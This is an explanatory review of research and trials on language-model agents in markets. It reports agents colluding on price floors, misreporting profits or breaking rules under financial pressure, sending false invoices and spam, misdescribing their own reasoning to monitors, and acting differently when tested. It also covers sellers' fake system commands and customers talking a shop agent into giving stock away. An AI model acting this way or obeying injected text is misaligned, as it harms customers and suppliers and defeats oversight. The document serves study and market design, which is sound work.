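*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), an early study of language models, tested two GPT-4 agents that sold slightly different products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost the seller 1. The competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages.

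Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Agents warned against undermining profitability earned a combined profit close to the maximum. Prices were lower when the agents were told that lower prices usually lead to more sales, but still averaged about 1.69.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then charged more than in the original run, and it charged less when given a plan to undercut instead. Concern about retaliation, which sustains high prices in theory, was therefore one cause of the high prices. The problem has persisted since GPT-4. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first set of instructions charged an average of 1.79.

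Agents don't seem to weigh future profit as precisely as the theory assumes. Telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is better than later profit left their prices almost unchanged. A stronger instruction lowered prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Keppo, Li and colleagues, who used a small open model from DeepSeek. Two agents that valued future profit charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The difference fell to 10 percent when one of them valued only immediate profit, and to about zero when both did.

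### Markets with different models

Real sellers will probably use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers that ran on cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. The sellers couldn't communicate, and each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33, at which about 2 percent of customers would buy nothing. The price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05, at which about 24 percent would buy nothing.

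The last column shows how much of the gap between competitive profit and the maximum joint profit the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
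| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers left, not because they competed. This hurt both sellers and customers. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in those four runs the price stayed there, although each firm would have earned more than twice as much at the competitive price.

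Mixing models made no significant difference on average. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because Gemini started highest and most sellers stopped adjusting after about 30 rounds. Only the market with one seller running each model was significantly less profitable for sellers than the average single-model market. The differences between particular pairs of models are less certain, and the ranking of models will change as companies replace them.

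### Price floors by the third round

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight Claude agents with identical costs sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war would only cut everyone's margin, and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using the public listings.

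The price floors are clearer evidence of collusion than the identical prices, which can also result from competition. Four sellers who all charge $10.01 for a product that costs them $10 are competing. If they all charge $20, buyers are much worse off, though the prices are still identical. An observer therefore has to compare prices with costs to tell the two cases apart.

Sellers' responses to a price cut also help distinguish competition from collusion. A competitive seller matches the cut because it would otherwise lose customers, and the price stays low. Under collusion, the cut starts a temporary price war that leads the undercutter to return to the high price, or the threat of a price war prevents the cut in the first place. The first few rounds after a cut can look the same in both cases.

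High prices don't always depend on the threat of retaliation. In Lee's experiment, once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. A seller that dropped its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three held theirs would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. This looks more like sellers who had stopped adjusting their prices than a disciplined cartel, and a rival that kept its price low might have brought prices down.

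Even matching a competitor's price can push prices up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired an agent with a program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. They split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21. This was a single run, but it shows how prices can rise without an agreement or a punishment.

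### When agents do compete

Bichler and colleagues also found conditions under which agents competed. In their main market, as in the opening example, two sellers offered the same product and all the customers bought from the cheaper one. Agents that set a price every round, using a full record of past prices, kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries, and every 25 or 50 rounds chose a range of prices to draw from, ended up near the competitive price.

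To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the record lowered prices most. Whether the agent chose one price or a range made little difference. A regulator who checks only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the feature that determines whether sellers compete.

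Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment. With the instructions that mentioned lower prices, 29 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 76 percent with the other version. The same wording did not bring GPT-4 down to the competitive price.

Other kinds of competition also give mixed results. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level. The larger firms held back production, while the smallest produced extra and benefited from the higher prices.

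Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Magentic Marketplace

Sellers can take advantage of a buyer's agent without colluding. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents answered for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. It knew what its customer wanted but not which businesses could supply it, and the businesses didn't know the customer's budget.

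The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Consumer welfare was the total value customers received minus what they paid.

When the market gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search. Even then, the leading commercial models beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements. Talking to the businesses was therefore useful, because it revealed details missing from the menus.

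When the number of search results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

One likely reason is that assistants rarely waited to compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which compared most, chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third only 13 percent. The order of search results affected the leading models much less. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

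Taking the first offer harms the customer when a later one is better. Suppose an assistant accepts a $14 meal from one restaurant, and two seconds later another restaurant offers an equally good meal for $10. The customer loses $4, and the second restaurant learns to spend money on faster replies instead of lower prices. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then deliver them together. This would add a short delay, and assistants would still have to compare the offers properly.

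### Manipulative sellers

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. These businesses invented awards or thousands of satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted fake system commands telling assistants to choose them.

| Model | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect |
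| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect, except from the strongest fake commands in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Vulnerable to several tactics, especially fake commands |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | Vulnerable to fake commands, invented awards and invented popularity |

Fake commands often led the vulnerable models to send every payment to the dishonest business. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. A model that resisted fake commands in one test may also still follow them if a seller keeps trying new wording.

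A marketplace can reduce the danger by giving assistants only fields it has checked, such as the menu, price and location, and leaving out free text. But an honest restaurant then can't mention an unusual feature that the form has no field for. The restaurant could still answer a direct question, but the marketplace would have to treat the answer as a claim by the seller.

### Customers who manipulate the shopkeeper

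Buyers can manipulate sellers' agents too. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal let a Claude agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Journalists needed no technical skill to talk it into cutting its prices to zero and giving away stock. They did it by persisting in conversation and inventing rules and management decisions.

Persistence matters because a customer usually loses nothing when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, 50 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Once one customer wins a discount, the next can also cite it when asking for their own.

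The shop should therefore keep its minimum prices in ordinary code that the agent can't change, and the agent should not accept a customer's message as proof of a new policy. A fixed minimum stops the agent from clearing out food that is about to expire, so the owner could set a lower minimum for such items or approve exceptions.

### What lowers prices in experiments

Keppo and colleagues and Garra tested several ways to weaken collusion. The table compares the average price with the competitive level for each market.

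| Study | Change to the market | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | Two similar agents | 22% above |
| | One agent uses a smaller model | 21% above |
| | One agent can't see the other's past prices | 7% above |
| | An older kind of learning program replaces one agent | 2% to 8% above |
| | Three agents | 36% above |
| | Four agents | 11% above |
| | Five agents | 3% above |
| Garra | Two agents told not to undermine profitability | 17% above |
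| | A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 7% above |
| | A hidden penalty for high prices | 2% above |
| | An extra seller that sets prices at random | 4% below |

Keppo and colleagues ran each market ten times and Garra ran each seven times, so small differences mean little. Some remedies also worked less well with a more capable model. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, two similar agents charged 57 percent above the competitive level, and hiding one agent's prices from the other reduced the markup only to 42 percent.

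Having more sellers helped prevent collusion once there were at least four, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight. Extra sellers also cost money. Garra's random seller cost nothing to run because it was simulated, but a real one would need stock and staff, and could drive out efficient sellers by pushing prices too low.

### Mixing models and limiting information

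A marketplace might try to prevent collusion by encouraging sellers to use different models, but the evidence supports this only for some mixtures. An older learning program disrupted collusion because it did not respond to the other agent's attempts to keep prices stable, but sellers in Lee's study earned their highest profits when Gemini was paired with Claude. Variety can also make a market unstable. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT sellers settled on steady prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Sellers may also have to give up the model that works best for them.

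Closing private channels between competing sellers is a simpler first step. It removes the easiest way to agree on price floors, though Anthropic's agents could still match public prices. It mainly inconveniences sellers with a good reason to talk, such as two small suppliers who want to share a large order, but they could use a channel that the marketplace records.

A marketplace can go further by hiding rivals' prices. In the opening example, if rivals need two rounds to notice a price cut, the undercutter collects almost $1,000 twice, and the threshold for sharing rises from 75 to about 87 percent. But buyers need to see prices, and a seller can pose as a buyer to find them. Sellers who can't see the market may also respond more slowly to real changes in demand. The marketplace can at least avoid giving sellers a ready-made history of everyone's prices.

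### Monitoring what agents say and do

Language-model agents write out reasons for their prices, so a regulator might check those reasons for signs of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the reasons given by nine models with the patterns in their prices. The most collusive model openly described its cooperative intent but misdescribed what drove its prices. The model that most accurately described what drove its prices also charged above the competitive level. A regulator can therefore use an agent's stated reasons as a lead, but not as grounds for clearing a seller of suspicion.

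Searching agents' notes for suspicious words would be a poor way to detect price-fixing. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34 percent of their notes, more than Gemini or Claude agents did, although all-DeepSeek markets had much lower prices. GPT agents mentioned it in only 0.1 percent of their notes, yet all-GPT markets had the highest prices.

Monitoring prices is more promising. Garra's hidden penalty grew with how far and how long a seller had charged above the competitive price. The agents were not told about the penalty and saw only that high prices earned less. In the last 50 rounds, the penalty took about 5 percent of profits under the instructions that had led to the highest prices. But Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate it, and might punish a seller whose costs had risen.

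Warnings in an agent's instructions are easier to add but less dependable. With an instruction to avoid collusion, the GPT-5-mini agents went from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. According to Lee, however, a written ban did not reduce collusion in the market studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), while outside enforcement did. Sellers who profit from high prices also have little reason to add a warning.

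### Fixed clearing rules

A fixed clearing rule, such as the one in a call market, removes the advantage of replying first, but agents can still learn to bid in ways that help one another. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid, so competition should have pushed both bids up to the item's value.

Agents bid close to an item's value when they were reminded that higher bids win more often. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below it. For an item worth $10, the second group's average profit was $1.15, compared with 6 cents for the first. The seller lost the difference, although nobody had broken a rule.

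After each auction, the agents learned what bid would have been enough to win. Withholding that information might make it harder for them to coordinate their bids, but honest bidders would also take longer to learn what an item sells for. Scheduled auctions also make everyone wait, which matters more when booking a taxi than when buying office furniture.

### Who is liable

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, but agents can reach high prices without one, and their owners may not know it. Fish and colleagues point out that a cautious shopkeeper who asked ChatGPT whether it would collude would be told no. US officials have nevertheless warned companies not to blame their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," a Justice Department official said in May 2026.

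Liability gives companies a reason to test their agents, limit what the agents can see and keep records. These precautions cost money, and a small shop that can't afford the tests might give up automated pricing. Experiments have tested automatic penalties but not lawsuits, so there is no direct evidence yet of how much the threat of a lawsuit changes agents' prices.

Deciding whom to blame is also difficult. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price high, charging an average of 1.85, while DeepSeek charged an average of 1.79 and earned more. A court could blame Gemini for leading the price, even though it gained less, or DeepSeek for earning the most, even though it undercut its rival. Holding every seller responsible would avoid this choice but could punish a seller that had only followed the market price.

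## Testing a whole market of agents

A market can fail without price-fixing or fraud, even if every agent does its job. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each have an agent that keeps one week's sales in stock. Customers usually buy 100 boxes a week, then start buying 110. The shop's agent orders 120, which replaces the 110 it sold and adds 10 to its stock. The wholesaler's agent receives an order for 120, so by the same rule it orders 140, and the factory's agent makes 180. A week later, customers buy 110 again, but the wholesaler and the factory have too much stock, so the wholesaler orders only 100 boxes and the factory makes 60.

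Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Each agent followed a sensible rule, so testing any one of them alone would reveal nothing wrong. The factory still had to cut its output by two thirds in a week when customers bought the same amount as before. To catch such a problem, someone has to run the agents together, change one thing and measure the whole market.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
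|---|---|
| Gains realised | Gains from completed trades, as a share of the most the market could produce |
| Response of prices | Raise demand or costs, and see how far prices and wages move |
| Spread of losses | Record each firm's largest loss, and how many firms fail at the same time |
| Recovery | Reverse the change, and time how long prices and output take to settle |

Averages can hide the spread of losses. Suppose 20 firms each have a 5 percent chance of failing in any month, so on average one fails each month. If they fail independently, five or more will fail in the same month about once every 400 months. If they all run on the same model and fail for the same reason, all 20 will fail together once every 20 months on average.

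A final balance also doesn't show how close a firm came to failing. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run simulated online businesses for a year. The benchmark records each business's largest fall in assets from a peak and how many mornings its bank account was overdrawn. For five of the 18 models, the largest fall averaged more than half the peak. In one run, a Qwen model opened four stores on the first day and soon spent three fifths of its money on inventory. It placed half of its 24 orders with fraudulent suppliers, and its account was overdrawn by early May.

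### A town of 100 agents

Most economic experiments with agents are too small to test a whole market. The review *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that many have only two traders and fixed rules. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a larger economy, with 100 agents in the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist city in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The town had 762 businesses and 3,981 items for sale. Software tracked every rupee, so the researchers could see where money stopped moving.

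They compared two-week runs with few tourists and two-week runs with many.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business, in rupees | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Total wages, in rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
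| Items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Businesses took in over a million rupees more, and less than 1 percent of the increase reached workers. The small rise in wages could be due to chance. As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90 percent to 20 percent.

The agents could have changed this, but they used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Agents changed prices readily in the price-fixing experiments, where the software prompted them for a price every round. An agent that has to think of raising a price by itself, among 18 other possible actions, may never do it. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that the simulation started with fixed menus, and that nothing forced a business that sold more to pay its workers more. The result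 therefore shows that these agents did not repair a gap in the design, not that agents in general keep prices fixed.

Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, and thirteen days later those agents still held 96.7 percent of it. People typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall, although studies usually follow them for months.

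Longer runs changed the conclusion that agents' wealth rankings hardly move. The correlation between starting and final rankings was 0.964 after two weeks, but fell to 0.832 in four 12-week runs and 0.752 in a single 26-week run. Inequality rose slightly during the first two weeks of the longest run, then fell and levelled off. Stopping a market test after two weeks could therefore hide slow changes, though one 26-week run is little evidence of where such an economy settles.

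Testing agents individually would have missed most of this, because about 96 percent of their economic actions succeeded. An overall success rate can also hide a particular failure. Over 94 percent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents kept sending invitations despite receiving thousands of error messages that explained the limit.

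The choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Switching from the Qwen model used in most runs to a small open model from OpenAI lowered median wealth by 23 percent and more than doubled the failure rate of economic actions. A market operator should therefore repeat its tests when a popular model changes. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, but that comparison had only six pairs of runs per condition.

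It should also test the mixture of models it expects. The startup Emergence AI ran five simulated societies for 15 days (Angelo 2026, Fortune). Claude agents committed no recorded crimes in a society of their own but behaved worse among other models, according to Malwarebytes.

The Pokhara results are of little use for studying recovery, because the table compares runs in which the number of tourists stayed low or stayed high. The researchers also ran simulations in which arrivals surged for about 60 hours and then fell back. Those runs are better for studying recovery because researchers can compare wages, prices and failures before, during and after the surge.

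### What agents do when their firms lose money

In Pokhara, businesses mostly gained from the change. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, studies the opposite case in three phases, with 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. The first phase follows agent-run businesses in a supply chain, where ordinary coordination failures can push a firm into debt. The second looks at which tools an agent in financial trouble uses to recover its losses. In the third, agents use a web browser to reach a simulated checkout page that hides the fact that the purchase is part of something illegal.

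Hollbeck and colleagues report that bankruptcies happened "a lot". Financial pressure changed which tools agents chose and how often they used them, and the solutions they found were often harmful. The researchers repeated the work in December 2026 with 16 newer models, including two with their safety refusals removed. Because the harmful tools were part of the simulation, the study is better evidence of what agents will do with such tools than of how often they would find them.

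An agent doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rational agent should choose differently when it faces being cut off if its resources run out. Suppose a firm has $100 and must pay a supplier $150 tomorrow or close. A safe sale would add $20, which isn't enough. A risky purchase has a 30 percent chance of adding $200 and otherwise loses the $100. The purchase loses $10 on average, but it is the only option that can keep the firm open. The supplier would receive $120 after the safe sale and $45 on average after the risky purchase, so most of the harm falls on the supplier.

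Several experiments suggest that the threat of failure also makes agents less honest or more willing to cause harm. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models chose harmful content more often when their survival depended on earning money, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gave four models the job of reporting a company's profits and warned them that they would be dismissed if losses continued. All four reported correctly in the two profitable years, but they sometimes reported false profits in the three loss-making years that followed.

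By contrast, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable link between falling revenue and misleading messages. Agents whose revenue had fallen over three days had 0.85 times the odds of sending a misleading message, but the margin of error is wide, from 0.28 to 2.45. The instructions might also explain the different result, since the models in the other two experiments faced an explicit threat to their survival, whereas these agents could only see their revenue falling.

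Removing the threat would probably not be enough. In a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung with the testing company Andon Labs, some of 20 commercial models deliberately broke rules to raise profits (Harvard University, 2026). *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found that eight models violated the constraints on economic tasks in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of cases. A market can limit the damage by closing a firm while it can still pay most of what it owes. In the example above, a rule that stopped the firm at $100 would leave the supplier $50 short, instead of $105 on average. The rule would also close some firms that were about to recover.

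### From one vending machine to fifteen companies

Simulated markets don't include real customers, so trials with real shops are an important check. For Project Vend, in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell dangerous items.

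It also lost money. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. Employees talked it out of offering discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

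In the next phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and added two agents, one acting as chief executive and the other as a second shop agent. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. They could still fail with difficult customers. Tangermann reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked the agent there into giving away its stock. That agent began with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

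Progress in simulation has been much steadier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, but newer models don't always do better. AI Engineer (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than expected, which Petersson of Andon Labs connects to Anthropic removing some training in business skills.

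A high balance doesn't show that an agent is good at every part of the business. *AutoVend* (2026), another simulation of vending machines, found that more profitable models were not consistently better at pricing or managing stock. GPT-6.1 Sol made more than twice as much as the next model, but no model led on all five skills measured.

In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of two larger businesses, a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because they had to pay rent and human staff, according to technews. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before GPT took over.

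Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* then removed most of the human help. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece. The agents had to come up with an idea, build a website and find customers. They had bank accounts and debit cards but could not send unsolicited messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

All 15 companies lost money. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per company. Gemini made one sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost only $89. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, though Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Ranking by profit can reward an agent for not trading, which is another reason to measure gains realised as well.

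The result suggests that much of the success in *Vending-Bench 2* depends on starting with a machine, a location and customers. It doesn't show that agents can't run a company, since few people could start one and make a profit in 77 hours.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a less restricted trial that went worse. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs voided. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The trial cost nearly $3,200, including about $2,800 to run the models, so a business that looks cheap to operate may not be once its owner includes the cost of tokens.

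| Trial | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Lost money | Restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler |
| *Vending-Bench 2* | Up to $15,515 from $500 | Nothing, because suppliers and customers were simulated |
| Andon Market and the Stockholm café | Still losing money in September 2026 | Staffed both businesses |
| Seven businesses, 72 hours | No revenue | Voided invoices and closed accounts |
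| Fifteen companies, 77 hours | 12 sales, every company lost money | Nothing, under the rules |

### How much agents trade with one another

In almost all of these trials, an agent sold to people. Trade between agents is harder to measure because published counts also include test payments and purchases that a person approved, where an agent did the searching or filled in the form. Even the trades that nobody approved may have a person on the other side.

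x402's reported total of 100 million payments doesn't separate these groups. If a developer has two agents pass the same dollar between them 1,000 times, the totals rise by 1,000 payments and $1,000, but nobody has gained anything. Purchases through ChatGPT's short-lived Instant Checkout don't count as trade between agents either, because people made them.

The clearest figures for trades that nobody approved are small. Anthropic's Project Deal, which had agents on both sides, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents made 12 sales to real customers without anyone on the seller's side approving them. Both figures count completed sales of real things, though neither is an estimate for the whole economy. No goods changed hands in the Yale study's 15,000 negotiations or the Pokhara simulation's millions of decisions.

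Payment companies could produce better figures. Signed mandates under AP2 already differ depending on whether the buyer was present for the purchase. A company could use them to report separate totals for the value of purchases people approved and those they left to an agent. It would also have to exclude tests, refunds and payments between accounts with the same owner. Sellers would need to report whether they used an agent, since a payment record normally shows only how the buyer authorised the purchase.

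### Limiting what an agent market can affect

Failures in such trade are small while the trade itself is small. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen as the trade grows. It describes agent markets by their origin (planned or unplanned) and their permeability, meaning how easily events inside the market affect the human economy and vice versa.

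| | Little effect on the human economy | Strong effect on the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The simulated town in Pokhara | A public exchange built for agents that trade real goods |
| Unplanned | Agents that pay one another in a currency few people accept | Agents that buy and sell in ordinary shops and markets |

Their main worry is contagion. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated traders helped cause a sudden, severe fall in US share prices. Agents that negotiate thousands of times faster than people could cause something similar in markets for goods or services. People with weaker agents could also lose a little on each of a great many deals.

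Tomašev and colleagues use the term sandbox economy for any set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, even a fully open one. Guardrails can make such an economy less open. Regulators could require agents for high-risk sectors to perform well in a closed market first, and let agents for low-risk sectors trade with people from the start. Agents could also use a separate currency, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money.

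Suppose agents trade in credits, and the exchange converts at most $1 million of them into dollars a day. If a faulty model tries to cash in $50 million, the exchange takes at least 50 days to pay it all out, which gives people time to find the fault. But the limit also applies to honest users, and anyone who expects trouble has a reason to withdraw before the others do. The limit also doesn't protect people from broken contracts. If a hospital's agent pays for supplies that never arrive, the hospital runs short whether it paid in credits or dollars. A boundary around the market therefore has to cover contracts and deliveries as well as money.

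The market's isolation can't be complete, as Tomašev and colleagues accept, because a market that never affects people would be useless to them. Tests inside the market may also give misleading results. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) notes that some models have behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a security test meant to block open internet access, and had compromised part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. A closed market of capable agents would need the same defences as any other security test.

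### Opening gradually or responding to what has already grown

Opening a market gradually lets its operator find failures while little money is at stake. An operator might start with a simulation, then allow real trades with a budget of $100 per agent, as Project Deal did. It could raise the limit to $1,000 only after the market had recovered from a test shock without a cluster of bankruptcies. Andon Labs is cautiously opening Pion, the platform behind its shops, to outsiders through a waiting list. It argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come before large numbers of unattended businesses.

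Brunnermeier makes a related argument about finance. If people can't understand how agents make decisions, he argues, markets should be segmented so that a part run by humans can keep working when the rest fails. He considers circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" in that situation. His paper deals with an extreme scenario, and he expects AI's advantages in finance to outweigh its risks. To maintain a human fallback, a company would have to pay people to do some of the work even when agents are cheaper. If agents handle every order for years, there may be nobody left who knows the suppliers.

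The main objection to such a plan is that it would be hard to enforce. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, open agent economy to arise by accident unless something changes, because no single company or government decides how permeable it is. Suppose ten marketplaces agree to keep agents' budgets at $100. If one raises its limit to $10,000, it attracts the most valuable trade, and the other nine have a reason to follow. Agents can also use ordinary shops without any new marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a fully open agent market is much the same as agents taking part in the existing economy.

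Opening a market slowly also has drawbacks. Agents miss useful trades while they wait for permission, and a closed market can't show whether real customers want what the agents sell. The 15 companies could show how hard it is to find customers only because they had to find real ones.

The unplanned route seems more likely for the economy as a whole, but individual companies can still set limits. A marketplace can cap its own agents' budgets, a payment company can limit how fast an agent spends, and a shop can refuse orders far above normal demand. These limits are easier to impose now, before businesses depend on agents that would exceed them. They work less well against losses that build up across many platforms, because each company sees only its own part. To detect those losses, a regulator would need companies to report large failures and unusual surges in a common format, much as banks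 already report their exposures.
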